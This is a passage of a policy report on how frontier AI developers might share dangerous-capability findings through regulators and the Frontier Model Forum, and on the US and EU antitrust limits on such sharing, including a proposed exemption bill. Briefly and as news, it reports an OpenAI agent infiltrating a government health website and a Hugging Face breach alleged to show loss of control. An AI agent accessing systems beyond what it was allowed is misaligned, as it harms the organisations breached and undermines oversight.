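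Staged release delays sharing the most dangerous details of a finding. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity says a publisher can change the content, timing and distribution of a finding, and suggests that it may be right to withhold one until countermeasures are widely available. Developer A could immediately tell developer B that standard tests miss a cyber capability, then disclose the kind of elicitation once B had tightened its security. A could withhold the exact method unless the retest gave an unclear result. All of this would have to happen before B released its model.

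Delay does not necessarily make A's method safer, either. A leaked method is of little use to criminals until they have a model strong enough to use it with. If open-weight models reach that level in four to seven months, the method becomes more dangerous then, unless defenders have already repaired the vulnerable systems.

The regulator could also restrict the method to named people, such as a few testers at B who agree not to share it with the colleagues who train B's models. This should reduce leaks and spillover, but B would find the agreement hard to enforce because testers change teams and take their knowledge with them. The restriction also leaves out companies that the regulator doesn't trust or can't reach. For example, a US or British regulator might be unwilling to send A's method to Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes GLM-5.2, even if Z.ai's next model most needed the test.

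### The case against secrecy

A developer that calls its method too dangerous to share is also protecting its lead. Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He adds that the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as though it did not exist, because ignorance can also be dangerous.

Secrecy may also come too late to contain AI's offensive cyber capabilities. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) discusses a June 2026 warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. In Uren's reading, the agencies believe that nobody can now keep these capabilities in benign hands. If they are right, withholding A's method from B delays attackers by a few months at most, and meanwhile B may release a model that nobody has examined properly.

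A third party can test B's model properly without B learning the method, but this answers the objection only if the third party exists and has enough access to the model. Otherwise, the regulator faces much the same choice as the officials in the bird-flu case. Given the numbers above, it should tell B the kind of elicitation and accept some spillover. The value of a delay also depends on the field. A few months may be long enough to fix many software flaws, but new vaccines and drugs usually take longer. Details of a biological capability may therefore be worth withholding for longer, which makes it more important that a third party can test for it.

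## Sharing between developers through the Frontier Model Forum

If Developer A and Developer B both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, A can warn B directly, without waiting for a regulator, under an information-sharing agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025.

### Who belongs

The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023 with a joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*. It helps companies and governments share information, develops common safety practices and supports research. Its May 2026 issue brief on information sharing lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

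The list does not include xAI, Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada or any Chinese developer. The Forum therefore doesn't reach some companies that could develop an equivalent model next, such as Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2. In the running example, A and B are members and C is not.

### What the agreement covers

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent about a year working out with its members' experts and lawyers what competitors could tell each other and what legal protections they would need. It also tried briefings based on members' publications. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards), the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

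The agreement covers three categories of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* defines:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who is behind an attempt and how it works.
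- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Sharing is voluntary, so A may keep its finding to itself and B may ignore a warning. The Frontier Model Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law. Its public accounts do not explain how these arrangements work.

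The agreement also limits how a company may use what it learns. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety or security: detecting threats, preparing for incidents, evaluating models, building safeguards, doing safety research, writing internal safety policies, monitoring for misuse, repairing a company's own systems, and training models in ways specific to safety.

### What A may send and what B may do with it

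A may send B the finding itself, because cyberattacks are among the Forum's examples of capabilities of concern. B could then retest its model, tighten security and change its own release policy. Agreeing release dates with A would go beyond sharing information and could raise antitrust problems.

A may also send the test. The permitted uses include automated benchmarks and expert-led attacks on a model, as long as they serve to identify or reduce safety risks.

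A is probably allowed to send B its elicitation method too. The Forum's category covers "information about" dangerous capabilities, which seems broad enough to include how A elicited one, and B would be using the method to evaluate its own model. But A has little commercial reason to share the full method, and could tell B only what kind of elicitation it used.

B may not use A's method to build a stronger hacking model for sale, because none of the nine permitted uses covers that. The Forum's example of permitted training is generating artificial data to close a known safety gap, so B could train its model to refuse requests like those in A's test. The retest is harder to classify, because it may leave B with a version of its model that is better at hacking. Training that version is permitted if B is only measuring the danger. Using it to find flaws in B's own software is arguably permitted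 too, but selling the same service to customers is not. A would find it hard to tell from outside which of these B was doing, and the Forum's list of permitted uses contains no provision for inspections or penalties.

The agreement does not help C. A could contact C separately, but the Forum's limits on use would not bind C unless the two companies signed their own contract. The regulator is also outside the agreement, and none of the nine uses mentions passing information to a government.

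### What members have shared

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had shared information covered by the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It said members had also used the agreement to write guidance on how models should answer dual-use prompts. In May the Forum added that sharing had led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies.

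The Forum has not said how many reports members sent, how long each took to arrive or how many were about capabilities of concern. None of its examples is clearly a dangerous-capability finding. Members may still have shared some, since a confidential channel can work well without leaving a public record. But outsiders cannot tell whether a result shared under the agreement has ever led another company to retest its model. The Forum could publish yearly totals for each category, and the typical delay between discovery and notice, without describing any finding.

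The Forum is also developing a common way to describe some of what its members share. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft scale the Forum published in November 2026 for rating jailbreaks that enable cyberattacks. Each jailbreak gets zero to three points on each of four measures: how much capability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The total determines a rating from low to critical. The gain in capability counts most, and a jailbreak scores zero on it if an attacker could do as well with existing tools.

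With such a scale, A could tell B how serious a jailbreak is without sending the jailbreak itself. The scale would not suit A's cyber finding, which is about what a model can do rather than how to get past its safeguards, but a capability report could make the same comparison with existing tools. The draft is open for comment until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

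### The exchange on distillation

The best-documented use of the Forum's channel concerns distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation is called "adversarial" when an outsider uses it to copy a model in breach of the owner's terms of service. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to help detect such attempts, identify who was responsible and block them. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, so most of the details come from unnamed sources.

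Competitors can evidently cooperate through the Forum, but in this case they had unusually good commercial and safety reasons to do so. US officials estimate, according to one of those sources, that unauthorised distillation costs US developers billions of dollars a year in profit. The companies also say that copied models may lack safeguards, for example against helping someone create a deadly pathogen. The information was also mostly about outsiders, so OpenAI could describe a suspicious pattern of requests to its model without admitting a weakness in its own testing or giving Google a reason to question OpenAI's next release.

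A would get no such rewards for sharing its finding. It would reveal that its own model is dangerous, help B test more cheaply and perhaps prompt a regulator to delay A's product. The distillation exchange is therefore weak evidence that companies would share capability findings just as readily. According to the unnamed sources, even that exchange remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed them to share about a competitive threat.

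### Sharing, incident reporting and incident response

The Frontier Model Forum wants policymakers to keep three activities apart. The table summarises its distinctions and applies them to Developer A.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set time | As soon as the company identifies an incident |
| Direction | Between companies, researchers and governments | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the incident |
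| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Official oversight | Containing and repairing the damage |
| Example | A warns B about its test result | A tells an authority that its model broke into a real company's systems during a test | A shuts the model down and closes the gap it used |

A's finding would count as information sharing as long as nothing has gone wrong. The Frontier Model Forum's brief even treats a private briefing to a government about a new capability as voluntary sharing. In slides for a May 2026 workshop at the US standards agency NIST, the Forum said it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

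The Forum warns governments against creating sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a duty to report. If a developer that warned another also had to notify a regulator, it might share less or nothing. The Forum adds that sharing quickly loses its value once companies fear penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage.

But if governments follow this advice too broadly, six competitors could know about a danger that officials do not. Recent incidents also give officials reason to doubt that companies will disclose problems promptly on their own. In November 2026 the Australian government called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate after one of the company's agents infiltrated a government health website, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California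 has sued OpenAI, alleging that the breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Both cases involve incidents rather than capability findings, but a company has similar reasons to keep quiet about either.

A government could avoid the problem by requiring A to notify the regulator within a fixed time of finding that it had crossed a threshold, whether or not it told B. Warning B would then add little to A's legal exposure, though it might add some because A's message could later serve as evidence of what A knew and when. The law could limit how authorities use such messages.

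Australia may combine duties with protections in this way. Its review of the health-website incident recommended considering mandatory reporting deadlines and exploring protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. The government accepted the recommendations, but Piper Alderman notes that its announcement of the planned law did not mention limits on how officials could use incident reports.

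### Reaching other developers and governments

In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and to build channels to governments as needed. In May it said it was working on the expansion. It did not name any companies or give a date in either document.

Expansion would help C, but each new participant is another place a finding could leak from. Including Chinese developers would be particularly difficult. Anthropic has publicly accused three of them, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of illicitly distilling its model, and members would probably hesitate to share dangerous findings with companies whose activity they are trying to detect.

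Some of the companies missing from the Forum have joined other agreements. In September 2026 xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia joined four Forum members in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories "will meet regularly" to set standards and best practices, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. When they met US officials on 3 December, they set dates for appointing auditors and adopting internal controls. The White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* mentions those steps but not the exchange of capability findings.

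Mistral, Cohere, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, a November declaration in which companies promised early warnings. Google and Meta did not sign. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that it is unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

An urgent finding can also spread without the Forum's visible involvement. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency announced that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The same day, in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, eight companies called for faster adoption of newer encryption standards. Five were Forum members, and the others were Apple, Cloudflare and Oracle. Cloudflare's chief executive said his company had received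 a briefing but could not yet give all the details, according to *'Do not ignore this'* (2026), a Reuters report.

The companies told other organisations what to do without describing the discoveries. This limited the information hazard but also made the danger hard for outsiders to judge. The US government said in a second statement that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat", and Reuters could not reconcile the two statements.

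### The proposed standards body

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also discussed a new organisation that would set safety standards for frontier AI. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with the other two on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the companies had been cooperating on safety for several weeks (Kitson, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, publicly proposed such a body in July, and ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) quotes a September post in which he repeated the idea.

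These statements confirm that the companies were planning something, but not that the body exists. Unnamed sources gave its tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* also cites unnamed sources for the target of a launch by the end of 2026 or early 2027. In early December there was still no public sign of a launch.

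The plan reportedly draws on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but that version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). A federal regulator oversees FINRA, and US law requires most brokerage firms to join it. Without similar backing, SAFA could probably bind only the companies that agreed to its rules.

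According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. This list does not include passing one developer's capability findings to the others, and the rules on incident reports might not cover A's finding.

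SAFA could be more useful to the regulator if it tested models itself, because it could then run the retest on B's model. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should do this or how to divide the work with CAISI. 李 reports that the organisers did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta, which is a Forum member, or many open-weight developers, although SAFA might cover them later if their models became capable enough.

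## What antitrust law allows rivals to exchange

The members of the Frontier Model Forum compete for customers, staff and investment, so a private warning from Developer A to Developer B is a contact between competitors. The main US law on such contacts is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court has long read this as a ban on only unreasonable restraints, because almost every contract restrains somebody. Section 1 applies only to agreements, so A does not break it by deciding on its own to delay a dangerous model, whatever the effect on its customers.

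Company lawyers have good reason to be careful, because the Justice Department can prosecute the clearest violations as crimes, and executives can go to prison. Private plaintiffs can also sue and, if they win, recover three times their losses. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a new lawsuit alleging that leading AI developers coordinated to slow the technology down.

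### Per se illegality and the rule of reason

Some agreements between competitors are illegal "per se", including price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up markets and bare agreements to limit output. A plaintiff has to prove only that the agreement existed. The court does not consider whether it did any harm or what the companies hoped to achieve.

Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs their effects on competition. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the Supreme Court described three steps. The plaintiff first shows that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can answer that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can then show that the companies could have got the same benefit in a less restrictive way.

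The outcome therefore depends heavily on which method a court chooses. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement between frontier developers to slow their work as a limit on output. It contrasts such an agreement with a joint investment in safety research that leaves each company to set its own timetable. The companies might have the same motive in both cases, but the joint investment has a much better chance under the rule of reason.

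### How courts treat exchanges of information

Exchanging information can also expose competitors to antitrust liability. A court may treat the exchange as evidence of a hidden agreement on prices or output, or it may find that the exchange itself restrains trade. Three cases establish most of the law on these exchanges.

In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes gave each other, on request, the latest price they had charged or quoted to a particular customer. They had not agreed to charge the same prices. The Supreme Court still found a violation, because a few companies dominated the regional market and the exchange tended to keep prices stable.

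The Court was more permissive in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), a criminal case about plasterboard manufacturers who phoned rivals to check the prices they were offering. It noted that exchanging information does not always harm competition and can make markets work better, so exchanges are not illegal per se. Courts should look at the industry's structure and the nature of the information.

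*Todd v. Exxon* (2001) shows how courts judge information exchanges between rivals. An employee claimed that 14 oil companies had compared the salaries of their managers and technical staff to hold pay down. A federal appeals court let her case go ahead. It asked whether companies in the market could easily coordinate, and then whether the information was current or historical, specific or aggregated, and public or secret. Regular meetings to discuss the figures also counted against the companies.

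Most of these factors seem to weigh against a capability report, because there are few frontier developers and A's finding would be recent, specific and confidential. But the finding concerns a danger in a product, and none of the three cases involved that kind of information. A plaintiff would still have to explain how a warning about hacking ability leads to higher prices, worse products or less innovation. That is difficult if A and B keep making their own decisions, but much easier if both delay a release soon after talking.

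### Why public safety is a weak defence

If a plaintiff shows harm to competition, A and B can't simply answer that the public was safer. The main obstacle to that defence is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true, because Congress had decided in favour of competition. Engineers who thought competition unsuitable for their profession had to take that argument to Congress.

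The decision leaves room for some safety arguments. A joint testing project could give customers more reliable models, and a court can count a better product as a benefit to competition. But the companies can't argue that competition to release models is itself the danger, which is usually the reason for a coordinated pause. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that public-safety arguments for such restraints do not fare well even under the rule of reason.

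The obstacle matters much less for a simple warning. If the warning does not restrain competition, A and B have nothing to justify.

### European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements, decisions by trade associations and "concerted practices" that have the object or effect of restricting competition. A concerted practice is cooperation that falls short of an agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), a law firm's review of recent cases, reports that a senior European Commission official, speaking about pricing software, said the Commission can act on an exchange of information without proving a formal agreement.

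Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a single disclosure by one company can be enough to infringe competition law. The Commission presumes that a company that receives a rival's plans and stays in the market takes them into account, unless it publicly distances itself from the exchange or reports it. The guidelines treat some exchanges as restrictive by object, including those about future prices, commercial strategy and product features that matter to customers. An unreleased model's hacking ability could be such a feature, because some customers would pay for it.

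Companies can defend an agreement under Article 101(3) if it brings benefits such as technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of them, imposes only the restrictions needed to achieve them, and leaves real competition in place. A and B might well meet these conditions with a shared test, but they would find it harder to defend a shared release schedule.

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler, which avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. At technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust, the three carmakers had agreed on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid and assured each other that none would clean exhaust better than the law required. The Commission told them that other parts of the same cooperation, such as standardizing the filler neck, raised no concerns. Similarly, AI developers who meet to discuss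 safety can develop a test together, but they should not agree to limit their safety work.

### Three messages from A to B

In the first possible message, A tells B its test result, that a model has crossed a cyber threshold and that standard tests miss the capability. This is probably lawful in the United States. It resembles the technical threat information that US agencies approved of in 2014, and B can use it to check its own model without learning anything about A's prices or customers. But B also learns that A has a powerful model and may have to hold it back. A can limit what B learns by leaving out the model's name and commercial plans, and by writing to B's safety team rather than its product managers. In Europe, A would need to be more careful with anything that describes a future product.

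Sharing the elicitation method would make B a stronger competitor, which antitrust law rarely objects to. The risk comes from the terms A attaches. Limiting B to using the method for safety testing resembles a common restriction in technology licences, which US courts usually judge under the rule of reason. If A shared the method only on condition that B held back its next model, the two would be restraining competition. Developer C might also object if A and B regularly helped each other pass safety tests and refused to help C. However, A is likely to worry more about losing a trade secret than about an antitrust suit.

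A's planned release date is the least useful of the three messages for safety, and it carries the most antitrust risk because it is specific, secret and about the future. If B knows that A will not release before March, B can delay its own model without fear of losing customers. If A writes "we will wait if you wait", it is proposing a limit on output, which a court could treat as illegal per se. A might have an honest reason for giving the date, since B may want to finish its retest by then. But A could instead ask B to finish the retest before releasing its own model, which does not require either company to know the other's schedule.

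Lawful messages can also create legal risk later. Suppose A sends B only the test result, and both companies then delay their models by two months. Similar behaviour does not by itself prove an agreement, but a plaintiff could cite the private message as evidence of one. B can protect itself by recording its own reasons for the delay at the time, such as a retest that found the capability. Its position is weaker if it delays before testing anything.

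Exchanging results also becomes riskier if the companies have already agreed to slow down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 that developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on development. Holland & Knight suggests that such an arrangement might use checkpoints, so that a model that showed a certain capability would need safety certifications before its developer went further. A's message to B would then help each company check that the other was keeping to the agreement, and a court would probably judge the message and the agreement together.

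### When a forum or regulator passes the message on

Antitrust law still applies when companies exchange information through a third party. If members of a trade association exchange secrets through its staff, a court can treat this as an exchange between the members. Recent US cases on pricing software raise a similar issue. Mayer Brown notes that two federal appeals courts asked whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information, in which case the claims could go ahead, or used each client's data separately, in which case they could not. The Forum would probably run less risk by distributing a test that anyone could use than by collecting every member's unreleased results and circulating them.

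Lawyers usually advise a forum to remove names, combine several companies' figures and wait until the figures are old before sharing them. This works for yearly statistics about jailbreaks but not for A's warning, because B needs to know about the capability soon and in enough detail to test for it. A better safeguard would be for the Forum's staff to remove anything about products, customers or dates and send the rest only to named safety testers.

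The antitrust risk is lower if A reports to a regulator and the regulator decides what to do. A's report is not an agreement with B. If the regulator has the legal power to order B to retest or pause, B is obeying the law rather than making a deal with a rival. This works best if the regulator chooses the recipients, writes the message and sets any deadline itself.

Informal encouragement gives much less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and tacitly approved their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that such approval could not make the scheme legal without authority from Congress. A and B might therefore still face antitrust liability if a regulator invited them to a meeting and urged them to agree on a pause. European law similarly protects companies from liability when the law compels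 their conduct, but not when officials merely encourage it.

### What reassurance companies have now

US agencies and Congress can reassure companies in several ways, though none fits A's case well. Agency guidance describes how officials intend to enforce the law, but only a statute can exempt conduct from antitrust liability.

In 2000 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued the main general guidance, the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*. The guidelines explained how officials would assess joint projects and set a "safety zone" for many collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of the market. The largest AI developers would probably have been too big for the safety zone, but their lawyers could still follow the method of analysis. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. They have since asked for comments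 on a replacement, and Just Security reports that the research organisation RAND and several other groups urged them to include AI security.

The agencies' April 2014 joint statement on cybersecurity is closer to A's case. Some companies had told the agencies that lawyers were advising against sharing threat information with competitors. The agencies replied that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing. The statement covers technical material such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it. A's description of a newly discovered software flaw would easily fall within that category. It is less clear that a report that A's model can find such flaws would, and even less clear that an account of the further training that produced the ability would.

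A company can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which officials say whether they currently intend to challenge it. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. According to Just Security, both often take months, which is too slow for an urgent finding. But the agencies can move faster, as in March 2020, when they promised to answer requests about COVID-19 projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information. A and B would also not need a letter for each finding. They could ask once about a standing procedure, with a fixed form for messages and a list of subjects that neither may discuss, and use it when something urgent came up.

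None of this guidance binds private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, although courts may find it persuasive, as the law firm article on Mondaq points out. Statutes can offer firmer protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and later extended, requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the agencies, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, rather than triple that amount. The act could suit a permanent joint laboratory for testing models, but it is of little use to an engineer at A who wants to call an engineer at B this afternoon, because the two have no formal venture to register.

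Section 708 of the Defense Production Act can protect voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises for national defence. It requires official findings and set procedures, so it too would suit a permanent arrangement better than a single warning.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further than the agencies' 2014 statement. Under the act, private companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange "cyber threat indicators" or defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose, or help each other deal with a cyber threat. If A's model found a flaw in a web browser, A could rely on the act to tell B about the flaw. The act less clearly covers a finding about the model's general ability, and it does not cover a biological finding. Just Security concludes that the act does not cover the current set of AI risks.

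The act may also expire soon. Congress originally set it to lapse in September 2025 and has extended it for short periods since. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that the latest extension runs to 11 December 2026. The annual defence bill that the House of Representatives passed would extend the act through 2035. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* describes a November letter in which 35 business associations asked Congress to keep that provision.

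### The proposed exemption

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would extend the 2015 approach to AI. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, with sponsors from both parties in the House. It begins with a list of six risks, which it defines by what an AI system has the potential to do:

1. A "covered nation" (China, Russia, North Korea or Iran) could steal, distil, develop or use the AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
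2. The AI could substantially help somebody develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. It could disrupt critical infrastructure, with serious effects on security or public health.
4. It could substantially reduce people's ability to oversee, control or shut it down.
5. It could improve AI capabilities autonomously in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
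6. It could be vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates one of these risks or benefits a covered nation.

A's cyber finding falls under the second risk. The definitions include risks that arise during training and testing, so A would not have to wait for somebody to misuse the model.

Companies could exchange information or assistance about these risks in good faith if their "exclusive purpose" was to deal with them. Any other purpose would have to be insubstantial. The permitted purposes include evaluation and testing, so B's retest would qualify. Assistance includes software, data and staff, so A could lend B its testing tools or its testers. The companies would not have to notify anyone. This clause would cover A's test result and its elicitation method. It might also cover a release date if B needed the date for safety reasons, but A would find that hard to prove.

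The bill would also protect agreements among companies to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI, if their only purpose is to reduce one of the six risks. Before starting, the companies would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing, describing the risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not need approval. The bill sets no waiting period after the notice and no limit on how long a delay may last, and it does not require an AI safety institute to confirm that the danger is real.

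Just Security gives an example of how companies might use this clause. A recent executive order called for a voluntary 30-day government review before the release of a new frontier model, though earlier reports mentioned 90 days. A company that wanted to give officials more than 30 days might fear losing customers to a faster rival. Several companies could avoid this problem by agreeing to a longer review, but that agreement could currently look like a limit on output.

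A receiving company would lose the exemption if it used the information for anything other than dealing with the risks. It would also need reasonable internal controls to prevent other uses. If company B sold a hacking service based on a method that company A had shared, B could not rely on the exemption. The clause applies to the receiver, so B's misconduct would not automatically remove A's exemption.

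The exemption would be an affirmative defence, so a company could use it only after being sued or prosecuted. The company would then have to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for the purpose stated in the bill. Lawyers at A would therefore still want records of every exchange. They would also still need to review messages, though the bill could shorten that review.

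**Forbidden subjects.** The protection for exchanges would not permit price fixing, market division, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), which announced the bill, presents this list as a general ban, but in the bill's text it applies only to the clause on exchanging information, not to the clause on coordinated delay. The exclusive-purpose rule would still exclude a price-fixing scheme presented as a pause. But if A and B agreed on a delay that shut C out of an important market, it could be argued that the delay was either a forbidden boycott or a protected safety measure.

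The bill would require the Justice Department to keep notices of coordinated delays from the public, even if someone requested them under public-records law. This protection covers only the notices and their contents, so it would not protect an ordinary capability report from A to a regulator. The department could use the notices only to decide whether to seek an injunction under the bill, so it apparently could not share them with a safety institute that wanted to test the model or with developers that had not joined the delay.

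The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction against conduct that violates antitrust law. The exemption would not protect companies that failed to prove their good faith and purpose. It also would not protect them if the Attorney General showed that their actions were reasonably likely to increase the overall risk, as might happen if A and B paused while a less careful company caught up.

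The bill changes only US law, so a message from A to a French developer such as Mistral would still have to comply with Article 101.

### The House text and the defence bill

Representative Bob Latta, a Republican who also sponsored the July bill, filed an earlier version on 18 June 2026 as a proposed addition to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). It lists nearly the same risks but offers weaker protection.

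| | Senate bill (July) | Latta's amendment (June) |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated delay | Protects agreements to delay or limit AI | Protects exchanges of information or assistance for coordinating such a delay |
| Prior notice | Head of the Justice Department's antitrust division | Attorney General and FTC |
| Power to seek an injunction | Attorney General | Attorney General or FTC |
| What removes protection | Companies fail to prove good faith and exclusive purpose, or the Attorney General shows that their actions are likely to increase the overall risk | Companies fail to prove these things, or either agency determines that they lack good faith or are unreasonably acting against competition |

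The difference in the last row matters most in practice. Under Latta's version, A and B could follow every rule and still lose their immunity because an agency judged their conduct unreasonable. Officials could act quickly against a cartel, but A's lawyers would have little of the certainty the exemption is supposed to provide. Latta's wording on delay could also protect the discussion without clearly protecting the resulting agreement.

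The exemption had not become law at the start of December. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. But on 14 July the Senate failed by 50 votes to 46 to clear the way for debate on the bill, according to MeriTalk. Members of Congress were still arguing over the contents of the final version at the beginning of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which describes the dispute in connection with limits on chip exports. A new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, takes over in January, and any bill that has not passed by then has to start again.

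### Does antitrust law actually stop companies from sharing?

The best evidence that it does comes from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum. In testimony that Just Security quotes, he said that members "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it at all. His account fits the earlier press reports on the distillation exchange between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

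A Just Security article by members of the Law Reform Institute adds that, in off-the-record meetings, employees of leading developers often blame their lawyers' caution. It cites a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that company lawyers would not allow much communication between ordinary employees without guidance or a safe harbour. Small companies may be even more reluctant because they have fewer lawyers to ask. These accounts are plausible, but the Law Reform Institute drafted an early version of the proposed exemption and supports the bill, and the employees' remarks cannot be checked.

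Countering distillation also differs from sharing a capability finding, because companies might have to agree to block the same customers or limit access to new models at the same time. That is much closer to coordinated restraint than A's warning is. The Just Security article gives no example of a capability finding that a company withheld because of antitrust law. A company that withholds a finding to protect its lead or avoid embarrassment can also cite antitrust law, and outsiders would have trouble telling which reason mattered most. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI supports the bill partly for this reason. He says in the sponsors' announcement that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent".

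Officials from both parties doubt that companies need an exemption, though their reasons vary. Mondaq quotes Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, as saying that antitrust laws "don't prohibit" legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who was running the division in September 2026, invited any frontier developer with a concern to a meeting. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible collaborations before judging them. OpenAI's Chris Lehane also says the companies need no waiver for their cooperation on safety.

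Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous and untested products. The current chair, Andrew Ferguson, suspected that large companies might use safety rules to keep smaller competitors out: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging".

Some of this disagreement comes from people discussing different proposals. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Kanter could be right that A may lawfully warn B, while Meserole is right that lawyers delay or prevent such warnings because no current guidance confirms they are legal. Guidance that explicitly covered test results, elicitation methods and shared evaluations would remedy this uncertainty. Mondaq reports that the Justice Department was considering updated guidance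 in September. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

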